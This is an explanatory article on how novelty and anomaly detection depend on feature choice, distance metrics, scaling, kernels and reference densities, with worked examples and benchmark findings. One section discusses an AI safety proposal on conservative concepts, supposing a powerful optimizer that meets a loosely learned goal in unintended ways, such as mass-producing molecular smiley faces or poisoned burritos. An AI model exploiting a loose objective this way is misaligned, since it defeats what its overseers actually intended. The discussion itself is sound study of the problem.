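# How judgments of novelty depend on features, distance and reference distribution

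## What a novelty judgment consists of

Novelty detection is the task of deciding, from examples of what is normal or wanted, whether a new case belongs with them. It is also called anomaly detection, outlier detection or one-class classification, depending on the field. Banks use it to catch fraudulent payments, network administrators to catch intrusions, and factories to detect failing machines. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". This definition doesn't specify which concept of normality applies or how much deviation is considerable. In their example, a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic.

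The task is hard because the learner has no examples of what it must reject. An ordinary classifier learns to tell apples from pears from labelled examples of both. *One-class classification* (Tax, 2001) describes a problem in which the learner gets only good apples and pears, and must then reject rotten fruit, other fruit and dirt. Such one-sided data are common. For example, recording a machine in good order is easy, but recording every fault would mean damaging the machine in every possible way.

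Some authors distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If the examples are cats, a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm an outlier, and a newly created breed a novelty. Ruff and colleagues mention the distinction and then drop it, because essentially the same methods detect all three.

### Four ingredients

Tax finds two elements in every one-class method: a measure of how far a case lies from the examples (or how closely it resembles them), and a threshold on that measure. Measuring distance requires first choosing how to describe a case, and judging whether a boundary around the examples is tight or loose requires first choosing a background. A novelty judgment therefore has four ingredients: a representation, a metric or density, a reference measure and a threshold.

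The representation, or feature space, is the list of measured or learned quantities that describes each case. With *d* quantities, each case is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. Tax assumes that points close together in this space represent things that are similar in real life, which is true only if the features are suitably chosen. In one experiment, vibration sensors recorded a water pump in healthy and damaged condition, and several one-class methods learned from the healthy recordings alone. When the methods used all five sensors and accepted every healthy recording, they rejected fewer than 40% of the faulty ones. Tax then dropped two sensors, knowing from information outside the recordings that some sat where the likely faults would barely register, and the methods could reject more than 80%. Compressing the remaining 64 features into a few summary components removed this gain.

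The next ingredient is a metric or a density, either of which can turn a case's position into a novelty score, a number that ranks cases from ordinary to unusual. A metric gives the distance between two described cases, and a very simple detector scores a new case by its distance to the nearest example. A density *p(x)* measures how much probability falls around the point *x* per unit of volume. A common score based on density is −log *p(x)*, which is large where the data are sparse.

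The phrase "per unit of volume" assumes a reference measure, the distribution or notion of volume against which one judges how concentrated the data are. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, explain why a learner needs one. A learner with only positive examples can count only one kind of mistake, rejecting a wanted case, and can avoid it by accepting everything, so it also needs a penalty for accepting too much. Tax and Duin assume that unwanted cases are spread uniformly over a region around the examples. The chance of wrongly accepting one is then the fraction of the region that the accepted set fills, so the learner should look for a small volume that still holds most of the examples. They estimate that fraction by scattering artificial points through the region and counting how many the detector accepts.

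A line of algebra shows what the assumption does. Write *p(x)* for the density of wanted cases, *q(x)* for the density of everything else, and π for the overall share of wanted cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a case at *x* is a wanted one is

$$\frac{\pi\, p(x)}{\pi\, p(x) + (1-\pi)\, q(x)}$$

which grows with the density ratio *p(x)/q(x)*. If *q* is the same everywhere, ranking cases by *p* alone gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio, and *q* drops out of sight. It is still there as an assumption. Ruff and colleagues point out that well-known methods such as kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine make it implicitly. A *q* with peaks of its own could put the same cases in a different order.

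The shape of the region from which artificial outliers are drawn also matters. A disc that just fits inside a square covers 79% of it, but a ten-dimensional ball that just fits inside its box covers only 0.25%. If the outliers are drawn from a ten-dimensional box, even a loose round boundary looks tight, because nearly all of them land in the corners, outside the boundary. Tax and Duin drew theirs from a sphere for this reason.

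The threshold turns a ranking into a verdict. Ruff and colleagues formulate the whole task as the estimation of a density level set, meaning all cases whose density, relative to the reference measure, exceeds a chosen threshold. For a tolerated rejection rate α it is

$$C_\alpha = \arg\inf_C \{\lambda(C) : P(C) \ge 1-\alpha\} = \{x : p(x) > \tau_\alpha\}$$

where *P* is the distribution of the data, λ the reference measure (typically ordinary volume) and τ the matching threshold. In words, this is the smallest region that still holds a share 1 − α of the data. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α at 5%, it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Raising α shrinks the region, so that fewer anomalies slip through and more normal cases set off an alarm. That may be a fair price in medical diagnosis, where a missed anomaly is costly, and a bad one in a monitoring system that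 handles a flood of data.

### Conservative concepts

The Arbital article *Conservative concept boundary*, now on the forum LessWrong, uses the same ingredients in an AI safety proposal for keeping a powerful system away from strange interpretations of its instructions. A conservative concept is a simple rule that covers the given positive examples and as few other cases as possible.

The article introduces the idea with a guessing game in which someone thinks of a set of numbers and answers queries about what belongs to it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits the answers, but it also includes −1 and every enormous odd number. "All odd numbers from 3 to 19" is still simple and has nine members. "All primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and has seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" has four, the fewest possible, but it just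 repeats the examples, so it can never include a new number.

Both "simple" and "as few as possible" depend on how they are measured. Counting members works here because whole numbers are separate items and the game gives each the same weight, which may not hold for physical objects. Simplicity depends on vocabulary: "primes from 3 to 19" is a short rule for someone who has the word "prime", but a longer one for someone who must first define divisibility. The answers also don't determine how much extra complexity is justified to get from nine numbers down to seven. Psychologists call a probabilistic form of the preference for small categories the size principle. In learning theory, *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) uses "conservative" for the least concept consistent with the training data within a given class of hypotheses, so the class must be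 specified first.

The rule should be narrow because an optimizer can satisfy a loose one in unintended ways. An early idea for aligning AI was to train a system on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A simple concept that picks out the smiling faces in the training data might also cover tiny molecular smiley faces, and a system maximizing the number of instances could make far more of those than real smiling faces. Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values.

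Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and then has to make a screwdriver. The simplest concept may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. A perfectly minimal concept would include only the original 10,000, and the system might report that it cannot make any more. Taylor and colleagues want a concept between these two, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether "conservative concepts" are a natural kind.

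Arbital's burrito problem applies the same requirement to food. The system gets five burritos and five non-burritos and must make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. Its concept has to be wide enough to include a burrito that differs from the first five in its molecules, but narrow enough to exclude one that contains botulinum toxin, even though no example indicated that poison was a danger. Adding a poisoned burrito to the negative examples may not help much, because the system could learn to avoid botulinum and still use ricin, or learn to avoid both and use radioactive iodine. The hope is that a conservative system would rely more on the positive examples, none of which contains poison. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) was debating the example by March of that year.

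An earlier forum post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, considers the problem when the only examples are good burritos. Its reference measure is a "natural" distribution *b* over burrito designs, learned from those examples, which it compares with the distribution *f* from which the machine draws its own designs. The machine's "bits of unnaturalness" are the base-2 logarithm of the largest value of *f(x)/b(x)*. Zero bits means the two distributions are identical, and 20 bits means the machine produces some design about a million times as often as the natural process would. A commenter on the post argued that the difficulty is finding the right *b*. If burritos are described atom by atom, the vast majority of the configurations nearest to a good burrito would be toxic, whereas other representations of the concept would make acceptable burritos easier to find.

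Readers of the Arbital article asked whether this differs from training a classifier to avoid false positives, and one suggested a loss function that weights false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives. The reply was that every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid false positives, and that the trouble comes from training data with ambiguities nobody has noticed. The exchange did not mention that a false-positive rate is a proportion of some population of negative cases, so a heavy penalty on it protects only against the kinds of negative case in that population. If none of the five non-burritos is a poisoned burrito, the penalty does not train the classifier to reject poisoned burritos.

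### Grading a novelty score

Researchers usually grade novelty scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies that the detector flags against the share of normal cases that it flags by mistake, as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area equals the probability that the detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal case. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) counts how often the anomaly scores higher across all pairs of one anomaly and one normal case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) adds half credit for ties.

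In the guessing game, if a number's score is its distance from the interval between 3 and 19, all four positive examples score 0. The number 28 scores 9, which is higher than the positive example in each of its four pairs. The numbers 4 and 14 lie inside the interval, so they score 0 and tie in all eight of their pairs. With the same score and the same normal cases, the AUROC is 1 when 28 is the only anomaly, 0.5 when 4 and 14 are the anomalies, and 8/12, or 0.67, when all three are.

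*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that scoring points by the ratio of the anomalies' density to the normal density achieves the best possible AUROC. This ratio is the inverse of the earlier density ratio. A score can therefore be optimal only relative to the anomalies the tester chose.

AUROC also omits the threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, and *Bounded AUKS* (2026) argues that a high value may reflect a favourable ranking without real separation between the two groups of scores. Different ROC curves can also enclose the same area, so two detectors with equal AUROC may behave quite differently at the false-alarm rate an operator can accept.

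In the one-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, one category counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Review for One-class Classification*, found that none of the top nine methods on this benchmark learns from one class alone. The leading methods use outside data as stand-in anomalies, or start from a network that has already learned to tell many categories apart. Their high scores therefore depend partly on background data or a representation that did not come from the normal examples.

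### Where the choices could come from

Two careful people can start from the same examples, choose different features or backgrounds, and disagree about whether a new case is novel. It is an open question what, if anything, would make one choice right. The most direct proposal is that whoever builds a detector should state the comparison distribution as part of the problem. Others hold that the purpose at hand determines which differences count. A psychological proposal uses human typicality, or how good an example of a category people judge a case to be. Some machine-learning researchers would use a network's learned features as a substitute for human similarity. Description length, the size of the shortest program that outputs a case, might give one universal measure for every domain. Others hope that more data and richer features will remove the need to choose. For conservative concepts,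 it is first unclear whether "as few cases as possible" means anything until somebody has fixed a representation.

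## How units, weights, metrics and kernels change which cases are far away

A change of units can reverse which of two cases is more novel. Suppose the only normal example is a person who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg. One new person is 190 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, and another is 170 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. In centimetres and kilograms, the straight-line distance from the example is 20 for the taller person and 10 for the heavier one, so the taller person is more novel. With height in metres, the distances are 0.2 and 10, so the heavier person is more novel.

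Straight-line (Euclidean) distance adds up squared differences, so a unit acts as a weight. Kandanaarachchi, Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *On normalization and algorithm selection for unsupervised outlier detection*, make this explicit. Dividing each feature *k* by a scale *s<sub>k</sub>* gives the squared distance

$$d^2(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,(x_k - y_k)^2, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{s_k^2}$$

For the taller person, this is 400 times the weight on height, and for the heavier person, 100 times the weight on body mass. The taller person is therefore farther away as long as the weight on body mass is less than four times the weight on height. The two weights are equal when height is measured in centimetres and body mass in kilograms, but switching height to metres makes the weight on body mass 10,000 times the weight on height, so the heavier person becomes farther away.

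If one case differs from the example more than another does on every feature, it is farther away under any positive weights. Such pairs become rarer as features are added. For two cases drawn at random with *d* independent features, the chance that one differs more on all of them is 2<sup>1−*d*</sup>, which is a half for two features and about 0.2% for ten. Kandanaarachchi and colleagues found a similar trend in a simulation. They scattered 100 points uniformly at random, rescaled the axes in four standard ways, and counted the points whose nearest neighbour depended on the rescaling. The share rose from 5% in two dimensions to 25% in twenty.

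### Nearest neighbours and local density

The nearest-neighbour score of a case is its distance to the *k*-th closest example, where the user picks *k*. It takes no account of how tightly packed those examples are. The local outlier factor (LOF) does, by comparing the density around a case with the density around its neighbours. For a case *x* and a neighbour *o*, it first computes a "reachability distance", which is the larger of the distance between them and the distance from *o* to its own *k*-th neighbour. The local density ρ(*x*) is the inverse of the average reachability distance from *x* to its *k* neighbours, and

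$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \,\in\, N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

where *N<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the set of those neighbours. A value near 1 means that the case is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a high value means that it is more isolated than they are.

The nearest-neighbour score and the LOF can disagree even when they use the same distances. Suppose the examples are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, 110, 120, 130, with *k* = 1. A new case at 8 is 5 from its nearest example, and one at 140 is 10 from its nearest, so the nearest-neighbour score rates the case at 140 as more novel. The LOF rates the case at 8 as more novel, giving it 5 and the case at 140 a 1, because the examples near 140 are themselves 10 apart.

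### Correlated features and Mahalanobis distance

The obvious remedy for arbitrary units is to measure every feature in standard deviations. Suppose we now have many normal examples, with the same averages of 170 cm and 70 kg, standard deviations of 7 cm and 12 kg, and a correlation of 0.7 between height and weight. A person of 190 cm and 90 kg is then 3.31 from the average, and a person of 190 cm and 70 kg is 2.86 from it. By this measure, the first person is more novel because both their height and weight are unusual.

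But tall people tend to be heavy, so 90 kg is close to what one would expect at 190 cm, while 70 kg is very light. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

For two features measured in standard deviations, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, with correlation *r*, the squared Mahalanobis distance is (*z*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*r z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>²)/(1 − *r*²). The 90 kg person now scores 2.90 and the 70 kg person 4.00, so the order reverses. Both rankings are correct. The first is based on how extreme the two readings are, and the second on how badly they fit the usual relation between height and weight.

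Because the mean and covariance come from the examples, the examples also determine the metric. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, show how this can go wrong with chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. With two of the constituents, malic acid and proline, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance flags only three mild outliers. The unusual wines have inflated the covariance estimate so much that they no longer look unusual, an effect called masking. The minimum covariance determinant method computes the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of the data, and the resulting distances flag eight outliers. With all 13 constituents, these distances clearly flag seven wines, and the ordinary distance flags none of them.

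### Kernels and their width

A kernel *k(x,y)* measures the similarity of two cases. It works as an inner product after an implicit mapping of the cases into another space, so it also defines a distance there, whose square is

$$d_k^2(x,y) = k(x,x) + k(y,y) - 2k(x,y)$$

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2*h*²), whose width, or bandwidth, *h* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The squared distance under this kernel is 2 − 2*k(x,y)*, which rises with ordinary distance but levels off at 2. Changing the width therefore doesn't change which of two cases is closer to a single example, but it can change their order when they are compared with several examples, because a kernel density score averages each case's similarity to all of them.

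Suppose the training points are at 0 and 10, and the new cases are at 5 and 12. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity to the training points is 0.068 for 12 and about 0.000004 for 5, so 12 is rated much more normal. At width 10, the averages are 0.73 for 12 and 0.88 for 5, so 5 is rated more normal. The order switches at a width of about 3.9. A narrow kernel favors cases close to any one training point, and 12 is only 2 away from 10. As the kernel gets very wide, the ranking approaches a ranking by distance from the mean, which is 5. Changing the units can have the same effect as changing the width, since dividing all the positions by ten and keeping the width at 1 gives the same similarities as widening the kernel to 10.

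People often use known anomalies to help choose the kernel width. Ruff and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel to detect thyroid disease from six measurements, and chose among 11 widths by AUROC on a validation set that contained nine labelled anomalies. Without feature scaling, the narrowest width did best, with an AUROC of 83.9%. After they scaled each feature by its median and interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), a wider kernel did best, with 98.6%. Even nine anomalies were enough to show that something was wrong with the unscaled version. On the test set, the final detector missed no anomalies and had a false-alarm rate of 14.8%.

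Without any labels, the choice is much harder. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven ways of picking a detector and its settings from the data and the novelty scores alone, using 297 candidates built from eight detectors on 39 tasks. None was good enough to be useful in practice, and the models they selected did only about as well as a state-of-the-art detector with random settings. Settings also affect which detector looks best. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 690 datasets and found that five of them each came first in more than 10% of benchmark configurations. The detectors' settings and the selection of datasets affected the rankings far more than random seeds did.

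A kernel can also encode knowledge about which differences to ignore. On photographs of wood, Ruff and colleagues found that a kernel density detector scored an AUROC of 94.7%, but mostly by reacting to the vertical grain rather than to stains and holes. They replaced the Gaussian kernel with one that in effect blurs each image horizontally before computing distances. Although the AUROC fell to 87%, which they consider a more realistic estimate, the detector's scores depended somewhat more on the actual defects.

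### Which re-descriptions leave a ranking unchanged

Each score stays the same under some re-descriptions of the data and changes under others. The table applies when the detector re-estimates means, covariances and ranks after each re-description and a kernel's width stays fixed.

| Score | Rotating the axes | Rescaling one axis | Any invertible linear map | Increasing change of single axes (e.g. logarithm) |
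|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour or LOF, Euclidean distance | unchanged | can change | can change | can change |
| The same after standardizing each feature | can change | unchanged | can change | can change |
| Mahalanobis distance | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | can change |
| Scores from ranks or copulas | can change | unchanged | can change | unchanged |
| Gaussian kernel density | unchanged | can change | can change | can change |
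| General kernel | can change | can change | can change | can change |

The invariance in the Mahalanobis row is exact for the ordinary mean and covariance, but it can be less exact for robust versions. According to *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022), approximate algorithms for the minimum covariance determinant preserve it only approximately.

The last column matters because many quantities have more than one reasonable scale. If a normal car does 10 km per litre, a car that does 20 is farther from it than one that does 5. In litres per 100 km, the same cars use 10, 5 and 20, so the car that uses the most fuel is now farther from the normal one. Standardizing doesn't change this, because it only shifts and stretches each scale. Agrahari Baniya, Aryal and KC (2021), in *A Novel Data Pre-processing Technique*, measured the effect on eight datasets by replacing every feature with its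 logarithm, square, square root or reciprocal, and then rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. They used LOF and isolation forest, a detector that cuts the data at random values of random features and treats a case as more anomalous the fewer cuts it takes to isolate. On breast-cancer data, the AUROC of isolation forest was 0.99 with the original values, 0.63 with logarithms and 0.41, worse than chance, with reciprocals. On a thyroid dataset, LOF improved from 0.62 to 0.73 with square roots. The reciprocal was a drastic change in this experiment, because the values ran from 0.01 to about 100 beforehand, but logarithms and square roots are common choices.

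Ranks avoid the problem, since an increasing change of scale keeps the values in the same order. Replacing each feature's values with their ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives a joint distribution called a copula. But ranks discard how far apart the values are. On a small lymphography dataset, switching to ranks lowered isolation forest's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.74. Agrahari Baniya and colleagues propose averaging a value's rank over many small subsamples, which keeps some of the spacing and brought the AUROC back to 1.00.

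Ranks also don't determine which end of a scale counts as unusual. *COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced a copula-based detector that scores a case by how small its tail probabilities are. Across 30 datasets, the detector's average AUROC was 0.51 using only the low tails, 0.71 using only the high tails, and 0.82 when the skewness of each feature helped to choose the tail. But skewness is calculated from the raw values, so changing the scale can still affect the full method. For example, the values 1, 4 and 10 are skewed to the right, but their logarithms are skewed to the left.

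### How much normalization matters in practice

Rescaling each feature by a standard rule is usually called normalization. The largest study is by Kandanaarachchi and colleagues, who combined 14 detectors with four rules. Min–max scaling rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1. Another rule subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The other two subtract the median and divide by either the interquartile range or the median absolute deviation from the median. The researchers built about 12,200 test datasets from roughly 200 sources, mostly by removing cases from one class of a classification dataset until that class made up 2% or 5% of the cases.

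For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one scaling rule gave significantly better results than leaving the data alone, but the choice between rules was much less clear. Min–max scaling beat median-and-interquartile scaling on 57% of datasets for the nearest-neighbour detector, but the split was close to even for most of the others. On average, the choice of rule had a smaller effect than the choice of detector, but the differences between rules were large on many individual datasets. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the gap in AUROC between the best and worst rule exceeded 0.05 on 51% of datasets. For isolation forest the figure was 79%, but this partly reflects the detector's own randomness, since rescaling an axis doesn't affect how it cuts the data. The 51% is more informative because the nearest-neighbour detector has no random step.

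The same study suggests why no scaling rule is best for every dataset. In a toy dataset, one axis had a range of 85 and the other a range of 8. An outlier along the long axis was usually easier to find with median-and-interquartile scaling, and one along the short axis with min–max scaling. The better rule therefore depends on the direction in which the anomalies lie, which a detector cannot learn from normal cases alone. Kandanaarachchi and colleagues could predict from a dataset's properties whether the choice of rule would matter, with 73% accuracy for the nearest-neighbour detector, but some of those properties rely on labelled outliers.

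Smaller studies disagree about the best rule:

- *A Multi-Step Comparative Framework for Anomaly Detection in IoT Data Streams* (2025) found that standardizing beat min–max scaling on data from connected devices, and that both beat raw data.
- *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) found that no normalization at all usually ranked best on three collections of time series. There the rules rescaled each short window of the series separately, which can erase an unusual level.
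- *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.833 on seven datasets with features scaled to run from −1 to 1, 0.824 with 0 to 1, and 0.818 with standardizing. Going from the second range to the first just doubles every distance, so it couldn't alter a nearest-neighbour ranking. The gap must come from the detector's own settings and training, or from chance.

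### Whether standardizing is a neutral default

Many practitioners regard normalization as neutral between features. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (2025) recommends min–max scaling because it removes the bias that comes from different units and lets all features contribute equally. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) gives the same reason for using it on dairy-processing data. The argument is sound for units, since scaled heights are the same whether a clinic records them in centimetres or metres. The evidence above also shows that some scaling is usually better than none.

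However, different default scaling rules give features different weights. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) scales features by the median and interquartile range for nearly all of its detectors. Min–max scaling equalizes the features' ranges but not their variances. A feature spread evenly over its range has a variance of 1/12 after min–max scaling. A bell-shaped feature measured on 100 cases typically spans about five standard deviations, so its variance is about 1/25. The evenly spread feature therefore contributes about twice as much to the average squared distance. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, warn that min–max scaling and standardizing can hide anomalies by compressing extreme values, and that a rule that helps in one application may do harm in another.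 Both rules can reduce the weight of a long-tailed feature relative to the others, which hides anomalies that show up in that feature. They can't compress a feature's tail relative to its own middle, because they only shift and stretch the feature.

Even when every column has equal weight, distances depend on which columns the dataset includes. With the earlier standard deviations of 7 cm and 12 kg, a person of 190 cm and 70 kg is 2.86 standard deviations from the average and a person of 170 cm and 110 kg is 3.33, so the heavy person is more novel. If the dataset also records height in inches, height counts twice. The tall person's distance rises to 4.04 while the heavy person's stays at 3.33, so the tall person becomes more novel. Real datasets rarely repeat a column exactly, but they often contain several measurements of much the same thing, such as a dozen blood tests next to a single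 question about smoking. In such datasets, the choice of what to record determines most of the weighting.

Converting features to ranks doesn't solve this either. *RanBox* (Dorigo, Fumanelli and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that searches particle-collision data in copula space, where ranks replace the original values, for small boxes that contain more events than expected. In the paper's example, one variable appears ten times in a dataset of 10,000 events. A box that covers a tenth of the range of each copy has a volume of 10<sup>−10</sup>, so the expected count is a millionth of an event, but the box contains 1,000. The search would very likely settle on this meaningless excess. To prevent this, the researchers propose deleting the variables that correlate most strongly with others before searching, but the user has to choose how many to delete.

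Mahalanobis distance handles redundancy better, because it discounts whatever the features have in common. But it gives equal weight to every independent direction in which the data vary, however trivial. Suppose a clinic measures everyone's height twice, and the difference between the two readings averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A person of average height and weight whose readings differ by 2 cm then has a Mahalanobis distance of at least 4. A slightly careless measurement therefore counts as about as novel as a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 70 kg.

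## How a change of coordinates can reverse a density ranking

Changing a feature's units doesn't change which of two cases has the lower density. Switching height from centimetres to metres, for example, multiplies every density by 100. (Units affected the kernel scores above only because the kernel's width stayed fixed.) But Le Lan and Dinh (2021) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a reparametrization, meaning a reversible re-description of the cases, can change which ones have low density. A detector that has learned the density exactly can therefore still depend on how people describe the cases.

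### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose *f* is a smooth, reversible function that turns the old description *x* into a new one, *z* = *f(x)*. The density in the new description is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much *f* stretches volume near *x*. Density falls where *f* spreads cases apart and rises where it squeezes them together. A linear map stretches every region by the same factor, so it preserves the density ranking, but a nonlinear map may not.

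Suppose a factory makes tubes with radii *x* between 0 and 1 mm, and the probability density of the radius is 2*x*, so wider tubes are more common. An inspector could record a tube's radius, its cross-sectional area, or the rate at which liquid flows through it under a fixed pressure. The area is proportional to *x*², and the flow rate is proportional to *x*⁴ when the flow is slow and smooth. The table uses units in which the widest tube measures 1 on every scale.

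| Recorded quantity | Stretching factor | Density | Tube with *x* = 0.2 | Tube with *x* = 0.8 | The 5% of tubes with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, *x* | 1 | 2*x* | 0.4 | 1.6 | radius below 0.22 |
| Area, *x*² | 2*x* | 1 | 1 | 1 | none, because all tubes tie |
| Flow rate, *x*⁴ | 4*x*³ | 1/(2*x*²) | 12.5 | 0.78 | radius above 0.97 |

The tubes are the same in every row, and any one of the three quantities determines the other two. The probabilities are also the same, since 4% of the tubes have a radius below 0.2 mm whichever quantity the inspector records. But an inspector who rejects the 5% of tubes with the lowest probability density would reject the narrowest tubes when using radii and the widest when using flow rates.

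### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh regard recorded features as one of many possible representations of an underlying object. A photograph, for instance, depends on the lighting, lens and sensor as well as the object. If two representations can be converted into each other, they carry the same information about the object. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose as a principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should flag the same objects as anomalies under any continuous, reversible reparametrization.

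They base the principle on ordinary classification. Suppose a classifier must decide whether a point is more than one unit from the origin. In Cartesian coordinates, it has to learn that the sum of the squared coordinates exceeds 1. In polar coordinates, it only has to learn that the radius exceeds 1, which is probably easier with few examples. But with enough labelled examples, both classifiers will agree on every point. Researchers have even trained image classifiers on JPEG-compressed and encrypted images with the original labels.

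More data removes the influence of the representation here because the labels belong to the objects. The stretching factor also cancels, because the probability of a label at a given point is a ratio of densities at that point. A density score uses no labels, and the stretching factor doesn't cancel. With more tubes, the inspector could estimate the density of radii, or of flow rates, more accurately, but the two rankings would still be opposite.

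### How far a ranking can change

A change of coordinates can remove the ranking altogether. With a single feature, the conversion to scaled ranks described earlier does this. The share of tubes narrower than *x* is *x*², which is why the density of the area is flat. With several features, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement converts one feature at a time, replacing each value with the share of cases below it among those with the same values of the earlier features. The result is a uniform distribution over a cube, where every point has the same density.

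Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 shows that a reparametrization can also impose almost any ranking. It assumes a density that is positive everywhere on a convex region, which is a region that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Choose any continuous score *s(x)* that stays above some positive number. There is then a continuous, reversible re-description in which the density of every case equals its chosen score. The proof leaves all the features alone except the last, which it replaces with

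$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The stretching factor at *x* is then *p/s*, so dividing the old density *p* by this factor gives the new density *s*. For the tubes, choosing *s* = 1/(2*x*²) makes the integrand 4*x*³ and the new feature *x*⁴, the flow rate. Someone could make a detector flag a particular group of ordinary cases by setting the score to 0.1 for that group and 1 for everything else, with a smooth transition between them. Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could manipulate a detector in this way without changing its model.

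One might try to prevent this by fixing the overall distribution in advance, for instance by accepting only representations in which the data follow a standard bell curve. Many learned representations aim for exactly that. Proposition 2 shows that this isn't enough. With two or more features and a positive density on a convex region, any two interior points can exchange densities while the distribution as a whole stays the same. The proof has four steps:

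1. Flatten the distribution into a uniform cube, as above.
2. Stretch the cube at right angles to the line between the two points, until a ball centred on their midpoint fits inside it and contains both.
3. Rotate the inside of the ball by an amount that depends on the distance from the centre. Points as far out as the two chosen points make a half-turn, so those two swap places. The rotation shrinks to nothing at the surface of the ball. It changes no volumes, so the distribution stays uniform.
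4. Undo the stretching and the flattening.

The distribution is the same as before, but the two points have swapped places. If one was an outlier and the other an inlier, their classifications swap too. This requires at least two dimensions because a continuous, reversible map of a line can only preserve or reverse the order of its points.

### Black, white and grey pixels

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that uses ordinary colour coordinates instead of a contrived transformation. They generate 15,625 pixels and arrange them in a square image. Each pixel is a point in three dimensions, given by its red, green and blue values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 10. A few are white, and fewer still are a particular dark grey, with each of these two groups spread over a cube with sides of length 1.

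The example works if white pixels make up 1/1001 of the black and white ones. They are then about a thousand times rarer than the black pixels but occupy a thousandth of the volume, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey pixels make up one in 10,000 of the total and have a density of 0.0001. (The white share appears in the paper as 1001<sup>−3</sup>, but the equal densities reported there require 1/1001. With a share of 1001<sup>−3</sup>, white would have by far the lowest density, and the image would almost certainly contain no white pixels.)

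The image should contain about 16 white pixels and one or two dark grey ones on a nearly black background. Most people would call the white pixels the anomalies. A perfect density detector gives white pixels the same score as black ones and flags only the dark grey ones, which are hard to tell from black by eye.

### House numbers and CIFAR-10

Much of this debate began with an experiment by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They used Glow, a normalizing flow, which is a network that reversibly maps data to a simple distribution and computes densities with the change-of-variables formula. They trained it on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

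The model gave house numbers higher densities than new CIFAR-10 images. House numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where a lower value means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the typical house number had a density about 2<sup>3,300</sup> times that of the typical CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits, but a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single flat colour had the highest densities of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Two other kinds of generative model failed in the same way, and averaging five Glow models didn't help.

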